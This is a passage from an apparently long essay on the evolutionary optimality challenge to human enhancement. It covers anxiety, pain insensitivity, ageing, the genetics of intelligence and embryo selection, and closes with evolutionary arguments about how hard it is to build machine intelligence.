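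But this doesn't mean we could do without the alarm. A drug that stopped all 110 of the woman's flights would save her 11,000 calories but expose her to ten lions, a harm equivalent to losing 100,000 calories. Nesse (2004) argues in *What's Your Law?* that blocking a defence brings a net benefit only if we can anticipate when the normal response is likely to be essential. Doctors can sometimes do this. They know that a patient who has just had surgery may get pneumonia if codeine suppresses her cough, and that drugs for diarrhoea are dangerous in *Shigella* infections. For many other defences, nobody has done the necessary studies.

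Modern life has changed the trade-off for anxiety. Few of us meet lions, which is an argument for a less sensitive alarm. But Nesse, in *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective*, thinks that we have far too little fear of driving, guns and electrical wires. A drug that reduced every kind of fear would reduce these fears too. He describes too little anxiety as a disorder at least as serious as too much, and says doctors miss it because the people who have it never ask for treatment. There is some evidence that too little anxiety is harmful. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites studies in which people with little tendency to anxiety survived less well than people in the middle of the range, partly because they had more accidents in early adulthood. The studies compare different people, though, so they don't show that a drug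 would have the same effect.

The case for a drug is stronger when panic attacks lead to further attacks. Someone who has an attack often reacts as if the danger had been real, and becomes more likely to have another. Nesse suggests that preventing the attacks may allow the threshold for panic to rise again, so that treatment eventually improves the patient's alarm system as well as reducing false alarms.

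### A woman who feels little pain

Unlike a panic attack, pain comes in degrees. In Nesse's simplest model of a graded defence, L units of defence do 0.05L of harm themselves, and the threat still does 1/(L + 0.1) of harm. Total harm is lowest at about 4.4 units. It rises by 14% with three units too many, but by 69% with three too few. If the body can't judge a threat exactly, it is better to err on the side of too much pain. According to Nesse, people born without any capacity for pain tend to die in early adulthood because they don't notice their injuries.

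Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, has lived much longer than that with very little pain. Abdella Habib and colleagues described her case in 2019, after an anaesthetist noticed that she needed almost no pain relief following a hand operation that is normally very painful. She also had the lowest possible scores on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said that she never panicked, even in a recent traffic accident. She lacks part of a gene called FAAH-OUT and carries a common variant of the neighbouring gene FAAH. FAAH makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contains unusually high levels of anandamide.

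Her case shows some drawbacks. She has often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled the burn. By the time doctors examined her hip, the joint had badly degenerated without hurting. She also reports forgetting words and losing her keys. An unnoticed burn or a ruined hip could have killed a forager, but she has had a hip replacement. Many people might accept these drawbacks in exchange for a life almost free of pain and worry.

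However, a single case is weak support for such a choice. Researchers learned about Cameron because she had reached her sixties and needed an operation. If other people with the same mutations had died in accidents at twenty, nobody would have identified them. Someone who has lived this way since birth has also had decades to learn to check for injuries, unlike someone who starts taking a drug in middle age.

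Drugs that block the FAAH enzyme have not reproduced her condition. Pfizer's drug raised patients' anandamide levels but did not relieve their knee arthritis pain in a trial published in 2012. In 2016 another FAAH blocker killed one healthy volunteer in a trial in Rennes and left others seriously ill. Later research found that this drug also acted on several other enzymes, which may have made it so dangerous, and no one could have predicted those effects from Cameron's mutations.

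### Ageing

In 1957 George Williams, building on work by Peter Medawar, explained how ageing could evolve without being useful. The nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann had suggested that old animals die to make room for the young, but a genetic variant that made its carriers age for the good of the species would usually lose out to one that kept them alive and breeding.

Suppose an animal doesn't age, breeds at the same rate throughout adult life, and has a 20% chance each year of being killed by a predator or an accident. Only 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of its expected offspring come after its twentieth year as an adult, because it will probably be dead by then. A variant that killed every carrier at that age would therefore lower fitness by only 1.2%, while one that killed them after five years of adulthood would lower it by 33%. Because selection weakens with age, variants that do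 harm late in life can accumulate, particularly in a small population, where chance has more influence.

Williams added antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a gene variant helps early in life and harms later. Suppose the variant that kills at twenty also raises the number of offspring before then by 2%. The deaths alone would reduce its carriers' fitness to 0.988 times that of non-carriers. With the extra offspring, the ratio is 0.988 × 1.02, or about 1.008, so the variant spreads.

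Williams predicted that animals in more dangerous surroundings would evolve to age faster. In 1993 Steven Austad reported that opossums on an island with few predators aged more slowly than opossums on the mainland, as Williams predicted. But in 2004 David Reznick and colleagues found that guppies from streams with many predators lived longer in the laboratory than guppies from safer streams. Danger also changes how crowded a population is and which animals survive, which complicates the prediction. The guppy finding doesn't cast doubt on the basic point that selection acts less strongly against deaths late in life.

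The philosopher Bennett Foddy argued in 2012 that ageing is a collection of separate processes that selection has neglected. He was replying to opponents of research into longer life, who sometimes argue that slowing ageing would upset a balance that evolution had reached. On his account, there is no such balance, and even someone who trusts evolution's work elsewhere has no reason to trust it on ageing.

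Foddy is right about variants that merely accumulated. His reply is less complete for variants with Williams's early benefits, because there selection did balance early benefits against later harms, and a treatment might interfere with the benefits. In 2000, for example, David Walker and colleagues found that one kind of long-lived mutant worm competed well with normal worms when food was plentiful, but lost when periods of food alternated with starvation. We can identify such a drawback and decide whether we mind it. A person of sixty who has finished having children may lose little by giving up an advantage in early fertility, and a treatment that started at sixty wouldn't affect her youth.

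### Where our values come from

All these arguments compare what selection favoured with what we value. But selection shaped our brains too, so one might doubt whether our values can diverge from fitness, or whether we should prefer them to fitness if they do.

Fitness and human values can diverge because selection gave us particular desires that tended to lead to reproduction, such as desires for sex, food and company. We can satisfy these desires in ways that don't lead to reproduction, and we can reflect on them and extend them. For example, concern for children may have evolved because it helped parents' own genes, but people also adopt. Selection gave people a capacity to love, but this doesn't oblige them to put fitness ahead of their values when they use it. Philosophers disagree about whether the evolutionary origin of our values undermines the belief that they track objective moral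 truths. The challenge doesn't depend on that belief, since Bostrom and colleagues allow any list of values as a starting point.

The objection does give us a reason to be careful when we judge a drawback acceptable. Selection may have made us too partial to our own group, for example, and people with that bias might underrate the benefits of compassion towards outsiders.

A different worry is that a trait we dislike may support one that we value. Neil Levy argued in 2012 that our cognitive limitations often result from dispositions that are also useful. The tendency to copy what most people do, for instance, spreads false rumours, but it also lets a child learn a language and a newcomer learn which mushrooms to avoid. A drug that removed it might make someone less gullible but much slower to learn. Levy therefore thinks it is usually better to change our surroundings so that they don't trigger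 our biases. A hospital can give its surgeons a checklist, for example, and withdraw it if it doesn't help. This is a good reason to try such changes first, but not a decisive one, because some traits have no known benefit and some surroundings are harder to change than a brain.

### The objection to mastery

Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, and Michael Sandel, who served on it, would object to enhancement even if it were proven safe. Kass worries that drugs detach feelings from the activities that normally produce them, so that a person can feel proud without having achieved anything. He also thinks the prospect of death gives life some of its seriousness, and would be reluctant to postpone it even if everyone stayed healthy. Sandel mainly objects to the drive to mastery. In *The Case Against Perfection* he argues that parents who design their children lose the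 ability to accept them as gifts. He also fears that enhancement would weaken solidarity, because people who regard their talents as luck may be more willing to share the rewards with those who were less lucky.

The philosopher Frances Kamm replies to Sandel that someone can want an enhancement for the good it does, without valuing mastery for itself. A woman who takes a drug to become more patient with her children needn't want to control everything about them, or about herself. Sandel's point about solidarity is partly a prediction, and it could come true even if everyone's motives were good. But it concerns what people would come to think about luck and desert, and a society can influence that through schools and taxes as well as by restricting drugs.

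Powell and Buchanan go further and argue that leaving human genes to unguided evolution is morally worse than changing them deliberately. Selection spreads a useful variant through the early deaths and childlessness of people who lack it, while a safe genetic treatment could spread it without them. J. B. S. Haldane estimated the number of these deaths and failures to reproduce in 1957. If each copy of a variant gives the same small advantage, and the variant starts at a frequency of 0.01%, replacing the old form takes about 18 for every member of the population (2 × ln(10,000)). In a population of 10,000, that is about 180,000, spread over many generations. Biologists dispute how many of these are extra, because in a crowded population some of the same people would have died early or gone childless anyway.

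This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks of the genome as a gift, since the giver would have to be indifferent to who suffers. But it compares evolution as it really is with genetic engineering at its best. In the twentieth century, governments that wanted to improve the human stock deliberately sterilised hundreds of thousands of people against their will, which was much worse than doing nothing. Doing nothing is also less cruel now than it was for most of our history, because a child with a harmful genetic variant can often get insulin, antibiotics or surgery.

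## A test case: can human intelligence be raised?

Raising intelligence is one of the most commonly proposed enhancements. Researchers usually measure intelligence with IQ tests, scaled so that the average score is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, which puts about one person in six above 115. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and an IQ score summarises that tendency. The score leaves out a great deal, but most of the genetic evidence relies on test scores or years of schooling.

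### Algernon's law

The evolutionary optimality challenge had a forerunner that was only about intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996): "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The title refers to a mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence doesn't last. Yudkowsky reasoned that the brain's main mechanisms were too recent to have become hopelessly entangled. If a single mutation could greatly increase intelligence, it should have spread already. Since it hasn't, it must have had side effects that outweighed the benefit.

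The law depends on the words "simple" and "major". A simple change is one a mutation could have made, and a major one is big enough for selection to spread it quickly. Yudkowsky's announcement of the page, *Sites* (1996), leaves out "major". That version is harder to defend, because a small improvement can take hundreds of thousands of years to spread.

The law is a claim about fitness, while the challenge is a question about what would be good for us and applies to any trait. Someone can therefore accept the law and still want the enhancement, as Yudkowsky did. He proposed stimulating the brain for years to strengthen one mental ability at the expense of others. He granted that such specialization would once have been dangerous, giving the example of a tribe's chess expert being eaten by a tiger. He compared the law to Murphy's law, which engineers find useful although it isn't strictly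 true. He later called everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete.

In *Algernon's Law*, the essayist known as Gwern (2013) uses the law to judge claims about drugs and brain training. Gwern claims that a healthy young person with an IQ in the 130s can do nothing to raise their underlying intelligence by 20 points. Practice can raise test scores without raising underlying intelligence. Someone who memorises word lists will do better on vocabulary questions, which Gwern likens to a child dipping the thermometer in hot chocolate to get out of school. For exceptions, Gwern draws on the three answers that Bostrom and Sandberg give to the challenge. The wording of the law also allows for changes that are complicated, small, or have a drawback we don't mind.

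Jan Brauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, offers iodine and coffee as counterexamples, but neither is strong. Iodine greatly helps children who lack it, but it corrects a deficiency, so it works once and does nothing for a child who already gets enough. Coffee is hardly a major enhancement. *What is Algernon's Law?* makes the better point that a drug's drawback may be easy to fix. If the drug uses up some nutrient, people can take the nutrient too.

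One family may fit the law closely. In 2007 Sanjay Sisodiya and colleagues described relatives with a mutation in the gene RIMS1 who were losing their sight and had unusually high verbal intelligence. The gene is active in both the eye and the brain. But there were only a few of these relatives, and people who are going blind may get a lot of practice at remembering what they hear.

### Four reasons why people differ

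Algernon's law is about a boost to intelligence that nobody has, but ordinary differences between people raise a similar puzzle. In most twin studies, genes account for about half or more of the variation in adults' IQ scores. If some genetic variants raise intelligence, and intelligence helped our ancestors, why doesn't everyone have those variants?

A variant that raises intelligence may do harm elsewhere, for example by making the brain use more energy. The variant and its alternative can both persist if neither is always better, as when one does better in good years and the other in famines.

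A steady supply of slightly harmful mutations could also explain why people differ in intelligence. Building a brain takes thousands of genes, and mutation can damage any of them. Suppose mutation breaks one in 100,000 copies of a gene each generation, and each broken copy lowers its carrier's fitness by 1%. Selection then removes 1% of the broken copies per generation, and their frequency settles at 0.00001/0.01, or one in 1,000. Each broken gene is rare, but so many genes are involved that everybody carries some broken ones. Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller argued in 2007 that this process explains differences in intelligence but not differences in personality.

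Other variants may have effects too small for selection to act on. Chance outweighs selection when a variant's advantage is smaller than about 1/(2N), where N is the number of people who effectively contribute to the next generation. For N = 10,000, that is 0.005%. Suppose 15 IQ points raised our ancestors' fitness by 3%, or 0.2% per point. A variant adding 0.02 points would have an advantage of 0.004%, so it would spread or disappear mostly by chance. Selection could spread a variant adding 0.3 points, because its advantage would be 0.06%.

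Finally, selection may still be under way, and useful variants may simply not have finished spreading. The four explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | How common the variants are | How large their effects are | How they relate to health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs | Often common, at a steady frequency | Sometimes large | Variants that raise intelligence do harm elsewhere |
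| Harmful mutations | The harmful forms are rare | Largest in the rarest variants | The same variants tend to lower both intelligence and health |
| Too weak for selection | Anything, depending on chance | Tiny | No particular pattern |
| Selection under way | Favoured forms become more common over time | Large enough for selection to act | No particular pattern, unless health was the reason for the selection |

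All four could be true, each of different variants. The last column also needs care, because a trade-off can disappear when conditions change. A variant that made its carriers starve sooner would look harmless in people who have plenty to eat.

### The race car

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu suggested that we might one day find which variant at each of 10,000 places in the genome favours intelligence, and edit an embryo to have them all. In *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube*, the biologist P. Z. Myers (2016) compares this to a novice designing a car by choosing every part for speed. The car would be very fast, but nobody would want its seats, steering or brakes. Myers also asks why, if a high IQ is such an advantage, its biological basis has hardly improved in 100,000 years.

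Hsu's 10,000 is a count of places where people's DNA differs, most of which lie outside genes. Myers mistakes them for half of all human genes. But the worry remains, because a gene that affects the brain often has other functions too.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor*. He first tries to strengthen Myers's argument with a gene variant that adds about 0.3 IQ points. About 20% of both Europeans and Japanese people have two copies. Since the variant hasn't replaced the other form in either population, Alexander infers that the other form must have some compensating benefit.

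That inference isn't safe, because the variant could have been spreading slowly the whole time. If 20% of people have two copies, its frequency is about 45%. Suppose it was 22% when the ancestors of the two populations separated, perhaps 1,800 generations ago, and each copy had the 0.06% advantage calculated above. Selection would since have nearly tripled its odds, bringing it to about 45% in both populations today.

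Alexander then points out that intelligent people mostly aren't worse off in other ways, which counts against the idea that every gain in intelligence has a drawback. They tend to live longer, be taller and fitter, and have less heart disease and fewer strokes. He cites a twin study that attributes 95% of the link between intelligence and lifespan to genes. One of his favourite projects is an intelligence test for dogs. Habits such as smoking could help explain the link in people, but dogs don't smoke, so a link in dogs would be harder to explain by lifestyle.

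This is good evidence against the claim that every gain must have a noticeable drawback today. But the 95% is a fraction of a small correlation, about 0.12, so intelligence and lifespan share only about 1.4% of their variation. Positive correlations can also hide trade-offs. Rich people tend to have bigger houses and more expensive cars than poor people, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car. Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong made the same point about animals in 1986. If people differ a lot in how many harmful mutations they carry, those with few will do better at almost everything, even if some variants involve a trade-off between intelligence and health.

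Alexander accepts that such a mixture is likely. He illustrates the puzzle with the physicist Niels Bohr, who also played football, had six children and stayed healthy into old age. He considers whether Bohr had one copy each of several variants that, like the sickle-cell variant, help people who have one copy but harm those who have two. Alexander imagines ten such variants, each with a frequency of 10%. If Bohr had one copy of each and his wife was typical, each of their children would have had about a 40% chance of inheriting two copies of at least one variant, compared with about 10% for other children. Alexander rejects the idea because the children of great men don't seem to suffer this kind of harm.

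He also doubts that Bohr could have had far fewer harmful mutations than his neighbours unless his ancestors had been hit by unusually few cosmic rays. But the shuffling of genes at conception can produce such differences by itself. If people carry 1,000 mildly harmful variants on average, and inherit them independently, the number varies with a standard deviation of about √1,000, or 32, so about one person in 40 would have fewer than 937.

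An experiment on guppies provides more direct evidence of trade-offs. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. After two generations the brains of the two lines differed by about 9%. The large-brained females did better in a test of number learning, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced 19% fewer young in their first brood. Myers's comparison to a race car fits these fish. But the drawbacks look like the result of limited energy, and more food might make up for similar drawbacks in people.

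Other trade-offs are within the mind, so more food wouldn't remove them. Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig (2011) distinguish two kinds in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*. In the first, performance on a task peaks at a middle level of some trait. Someone who switches between ideas too readily struggles to finish anything, while someone who switches too slowly keeps trying a method that isn't working. A stimulant can therefore help people who start below the peak and make others worse. In the second kind, getting better at one task makes a person worse at another. The psychologist Alexander Luria described a man who could recall lists of words many years later but had trouble recognising faces, because he remembered every change of expression.

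Hills and Hertwig are right that more isn't always better for attention or memory. Their argument applies less directly to general intelligence, a tendency to do well across many tasks. A variant that improved memory but harmed reasoning would do little to raise an overall IQ score. A person can still have too much of a trait that IQ tests reward. Someone might also reasonably accept a loss in another ability. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, for example, that better abstract reasoning could be worth having even if it left less of the brain for processing smells or finding landmarks.

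### What the genomes show

In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues analysed genetic data and test scores from about 270,000 people and found 205 places in the genome linked to intelligence. Each common variant had a tiny effect. This pattern fits variants that selection barely affects, or is slowly making more or less common, better than it fits a few large trade-offs.

The study also estimated genetic correlations, which measure, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far the variants that raise one trait also tend to raise another. Variants associated with higher intelligence tended to be associated with longer life and a lower risk of schizophrenia (a correlation of about −0.2), depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but with a higher risk of autism (about 0.25). The link with autism applies only to common variants; the rare mutations that contribute to autism often cause intellectual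 disability.

An overall correlation can hide variants with the opposite association. In 2020, Olav Smeland and colleagues looked for places in the genome that affect both intelligence and a psychiatric condition. For schizophrenia, they found 75 such places. The riskier variant went with lower intelligence at 61 of them and with higher intelligence at the other 14. For bipolar disorder, the riskier variant went with higher intelligence at 9 of 12 places. Some trade-offs of the kind Myers suspected therefore probably exist, though they aren't the rule.

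Even a genetic correlation doesn't prove that the same variants cause both traits. If clever people tend to marry tall people, their children will inherit variants for both traits, so the two sets of variants will occur together even if neither set affects the other trait. Richard Border and colleagues showed in 2022 that mating patterns like this could account for a substantial part of many published genetic correlations. This weakens both Alexander's evidence from height and the psychiatric evidence.

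Evidence also suggests that harmful mutations contribute to differences in intelligence. In 2018 W. David Hill and colleagues studied about 20,000 Scottish volunteers, many of them related. They estimated that common variants accounted for 23% of the differences in intelligence and that other genetic effects, probably from rarer variants, accounted for another 31%. In 2023 Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues identified eight genes in which rare, damaging variants lower adults' cognitive performance. But Hill's estimate for rarer variants may be too high, because relatives share surroundings as well as genes. In 2025 Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues analysed whole genomes and found that, on average across 34 traits, rare variants accounted for about a fifth of heritability and common ones for about two-thirds.

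Selection seems to have continued into recent times. In the ancient genomes that Akbari and colleagues analysed, variants now associated with higher test scores and more schooling became more common in West Eurasia, while variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia became rarer. Nobody knows how these variants helped Bronze Age farmers, and their advantage may have had nothing to do with thinking. Similar claims also have a poor record. The evidence that selection had made northern Europeans taller once looked strong, but in 2019 two groups reported that most of the signal came from failing to correct fully for differences in ancestry.

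Selection may even have changed direction. Augustine Kong and colleagues found in 2017 that Icelanders with more genetic variants linked to education had fewer children. The average genetic score for education fell by about 1% of a standard deviation per decade among people born between 1910 and 1990. If that is typical of rich countries, higher intelligence now leads people to have fewer children. Most people wouldn't mind that disadvantage, so it is a case of value discordance rather than a hidden harm.

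Algernon's law is probably right that no common mutation greatly raises intelligence without a drawback. Researchers have searched the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people and would easily have found one. But many mutations give small improvements, and the evidence suggests that selection had not yet spread many of these to everyone.

### Choosing among ten embryos

Parents who use IVF can already try to take advantage of these small differences. A laboratory reads the DNA of each embryo and adds up the estimated effects of its variants to produce a polygenic score. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

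Suppose a score explains 5% of the variance in IQ, about what Savage and colleagues achieved. Only half of the genetic variance in a population is found among the children of the same parents, so the scores of a couple's embryos vary less than those of strangers. Their standard deviation, in IQ points, is

√(0.05/2) × 15 ≈ 2.4.

The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain over choosing an embryo at random is therefore 1.54 × 2.4, or about 3.7 points.

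Real parents should expect a smaller gain. Some of a score's accuracy comes from differences between families, because parents who pass on variants linked to education may also provide more books, and that part doesn't help in choosing between siblings. If it made the estimated effects 20% too large, the gain would fall to about 3 points. Most scores are based on data from people of European descent and work less well for everyone else, and a score that explains a quarter as much of the variance gives half the gain. The chosen embryo may also fail to develop. Many couples start with fewer than ten embryos, and with five the original gain of 3.7 points falls to 2.8.

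Even 3.7 points is small compared with the usual differences between siblings. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, a child from the top-scoring embryo would have a higher IQ than a child from a randomly chosen one only about 60% of the time. For comparison, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob concluded in 2018 that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by 1 to 5 points.

Published estimates differ mainly because they are based on different scores. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points, but they assumed a perfect score for a trait that is half heritable. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos using the scores then available and found a gain of about 2.5 points. They also studied 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of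 them.

Companies make larger claims. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that Heliospect Genomics was offering to help couples choose among as many as 100 embryos for up to $50,000, and that its staff spoke of gaining more than six IQ points. Such a claim is hard to judge without knowing the number of embryos. The best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the score that explains 5% of the variance would be enough to gain six points. With ten embryos, the score would have to explain about 13.5% of the variance between people and work just as well between siblings.

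In June 2025 Nucleus Genomics began selling an analysis of up to 20 embryos for about $6,000, with IQ among the traits it predicts. Herasight launched a more expensive service soon after. Shai Carmi, the senior author of the 2019 study, told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that choosing an embryo for IQ might add three or four points on average. Better genetic scores will raise that figure, but Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points is roughly the limit for ten embryos if half the variation in IQ is heritable.

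If the correlations between intelligence and both autism and schizophrenia reflect real shared effects, choosing for intelligence would also change a child's chances of having either condition. On a rough calculation, a gain of 3.7 points would raise the chance of autism from 2% to about 2.2% and lower the chance of schizophrenia from 1% to about 0.9%. Parents might reasonably disagree about whether to accept these changes.

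Embryo selection easily meets the challenge of explaining why humans haven't already evolved to be that way, because some people already are. Each embryo has an ordinary combination of its parents' genetic variants, and any of them might have become the couple's child without the test. If a few extra IQ points had a serious hidden drawback, we would expect to see it in people who are slightly cleverer than their siblings. The main objections to buying the test are that it has little effect, that IVF carries its own risks, and that parents may expect too much of the child.

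### Editing many variants at once

Selection is limited to the variants the parents have, while an editor could in theory combine the best variants from the whole population. In a simple model, 10,000 places in the genome affect IQ equally, and each has a good and a bad form that are equally common. People have two copies of each place, so an average person has 10,000 good copies out of 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 71. If genes account for half the variance in IQ, their effects have a standard deviation of 10.6 points, so replacing a bad copy with a good one adds 10.6/71, or 0.15 points. Replacing all 10,000 bad copies would then add 1,500 points, or 100 standard deviations. Hsu arrived at a similar figure.

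Nobody knows what an IQ of 1,600 would mean, but the calculation shows how much genetic variation remains for selection or editing to act on. On the same assumptions, 100 single-copy edits would add 15 points, enough to move an average child into the top sixth of the population.

Even 100 edits would face severe practical obstacles. An editor would have to find the variants that cause differences in intelligence, because changing nearby variants that only predict those differences would do nothing. Embryo selection can use both kinds. Editing can also damage an embryo. In 2020 Michael Zuccaro and colleagues reported that cutting a single site in human embryos often led to the loss of part or all of a chromosome. Newer methods avoid cutting both strands of DNA, but if each edit still had a 1% chance of doing serious harm, only about 37% of embryos (0.99¹⁰⁰) would come through 100 edits unharmed.

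In *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025), Peter Visscher and colleagues modelled how editing many variants would affect the risk of diseases such as Alzheimer's. They estimated that editing about ten variants could greatly reduce a person's risk of some of these diseases, but warned that a variant that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another. Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell replied that embryo editing was unsafe and unproven, and that scientists often don't know which variants cause disease. Safety and identifying the right variants would both be harder problems for intelligence, because each variant has a smaller effect and hundreds of edits would be needed.

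### Where the straight line may bend

Alexander argues that a designed baby with an IQ of 150 should have about the same mix of drawbacks as a person born with one, and most parents would be glad to have a child like that. But people with an IQ of 150 usually owe part of it to upbringing and luck. If genes account for half the variance, their genes put them on average only 25 points above the mean, and about one person in 110 has a genetic advantage that large. An editor who wanted an expected IQ of 150 would have to get all 50 points from genes. Fewer than one person in 700,000 has a genome like that, so there would be hardly anyone we could study to learn whether such a genome is safe.

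Further from the average, there would be nobody. The forecast of 1,500 points assumes that each edit adds the same amount regardless of how many others there are. This is a good approximation among people alive today, and researchers have found little sign that interactions between genes matter much for most traits. But a curve can look straight over a short stretch. Suppose a genetic score of x points above average raises IQ by x − 0.005x². At x = 10 the gain is 9.5, and few studies would detect the half-point difference. At x = 100 the gain is 50, and at x = 200 it is zero.

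Alexander describes one way this could happen. Suppose ten genes protect the heart, and each has a variant that gives up that protection for a little more intelligence. A person with one or two of these variants will be fine because the other genes still protect the heart, but a person with all ten may die young. Most people would have only a few, so a study of ordinary people might find no link with heart disease. Someone editing genes to raise intelligence might then choose all ten.

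Animal breeding shows that as breeders accumulate genetic variants, the effects can keep adding up until a trait is far beyond its original range. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised meat chickens of a 1957 type and a 2005 type on the same feed. At eight weeks the older type weighed about 0.9 kg and the newer one 4.2 kg. But fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, and farmers have to ration breeding birds' food to keep them from becoming too fat to reproduce.

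The case for a small gain is therefore stronger than the case for a large one. For a gain of a few points, millions of healthy people already have similar genomes, and there are harmless explanations for why the rest of us lack the trait. For a jump beyond the human range, we might still explain why selection never got there, since there was neither enough time nor much selective pressure to assemble so many weak variants. But that would remove only the evolutionary reason for suspicion, and the predicted result would still be untested. Chicken breeders could see how each generation turned out before breeding the next, and this took less than a year. In humans, each such step would be tested on children and would take decades.

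## What evolved brains show about building machine intelligence

A common reason for expecting engineers to build a machine that thinks is that evolution produced people, though it began with no brains and no plan. Like evolution, these engineers have no existing brain to modify, whereas breeders and gene editors start with one that evolution has already built.

### The argument from existence

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and Moravec thought animals were similar evidence that machine intelligence is possible. He argued that if evolution has made something, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult. He believed engineers mainly lacked computing power. By his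 estimate, computers were up to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system, and the gap could close in ten years.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, disputes this. It argues that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough with the ideas then available, while existing computers might be enough if someone programmed them well. The example of birds can't settle the disagreement, because it proves that flight is possible but doesn't show whether people trying to build an aircraft lack engines or ideas.

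The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a simple form, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom quote:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, by mechanical and non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. So we can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

Few scientists would dispute the first premise. The second is much bolder, because it moves from what nature did over billions of years to what engineers can do soon. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments for it in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* One argument is that if a process without foresight could find a design for intelligence, such designs can't be very hard to find, so engineers should be able to find one too. The other is that we could run an evolutionary process on computers fast enough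 to repeat the relevant work within a human lifetime.

The argument from difficulty requires evidence about engineers as well as about evolution. Someone who is sure that engineers can solve problems evolution couldn't will expect AI however hard intelligence was to evolve. Anyone less sure will want to know whether engineers are at least as good as evolution at such problems. Engineers' record is mixed. Aircraft fly faster than any bird, but nobody has built a fly-sized machine that finds its own food and reproduces.

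### Luck that nobody could notice

Both arguments also assume that intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce, which our own existence doesn't prove.

Suppose a million planets have life. If intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, there will be 100,000 civilisations. If it evolves on only one in a million, there will be about one. In both cases, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, so the fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't tell us how likely that was. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and they consider odds as low as one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. At those odds, a computer that repeated Earth's evolution would almost certainly produce nothing intelligent.

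How much this matters depends on the rule we use for reasoning about our own existence. Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to compare two such rules. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. A woman who knows all this finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms, and she must judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

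Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of some class of observers, here all the people in the rooms. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, only 1% are. The probability of heads is therefore 0.5 × 1/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 99%. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that she should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before she looks at her room number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing her room number then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads is 50%.

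In the million-planet example, suppose we start by giving each hypothesis a 50% chance. Under self-sampling, each stays at 50%, since all civilised observers find that intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. Under self-indication, the easy hypothesis becomes 100,000 times as likely as the hard one, because it implies 100,000 times as many civilisations like ours.

Self-indication would rescue the existence argument, but we would then be drawing a confident conclusion about biology from hardly any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain that we live in one. Even self-indication doesn't favour the hypotheses on which intelligence evolves most easily. If intelligence usually evolved within a few hundred million years, few civilisations would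 find, as we do, that it took more than four billion years and that no aliens were in sight.

Self-sampling also has a problem, because its answer can change with the class of observers we choose, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Philosophers haven't settled which rule is right, so evidence that counts under both is especially valuable.

### Crows and octopuses

The selection effect guarantees that we will find intelligence in our own ancestry but not in other lineages, so clever animals that are only distantly related to us are evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

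The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains, good memories and some use of tools. Hoffmann quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that "evolution built minds twice over". Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Research quoted in DeLong's *Hoisted from the Archives* suggests that the brain regions birds and mammals use for complex thought also evolved separately. They develop in different parts of the brain and in a different order, although the mature circuits look much alike.

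All this would be surprising if evolving a crow's brain from a worm's nervous system required enormous luck. But these lineages are not fully independent. They all inherited neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once, and may have inherited less obvious advantages too. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that were already present in the common ancestor.

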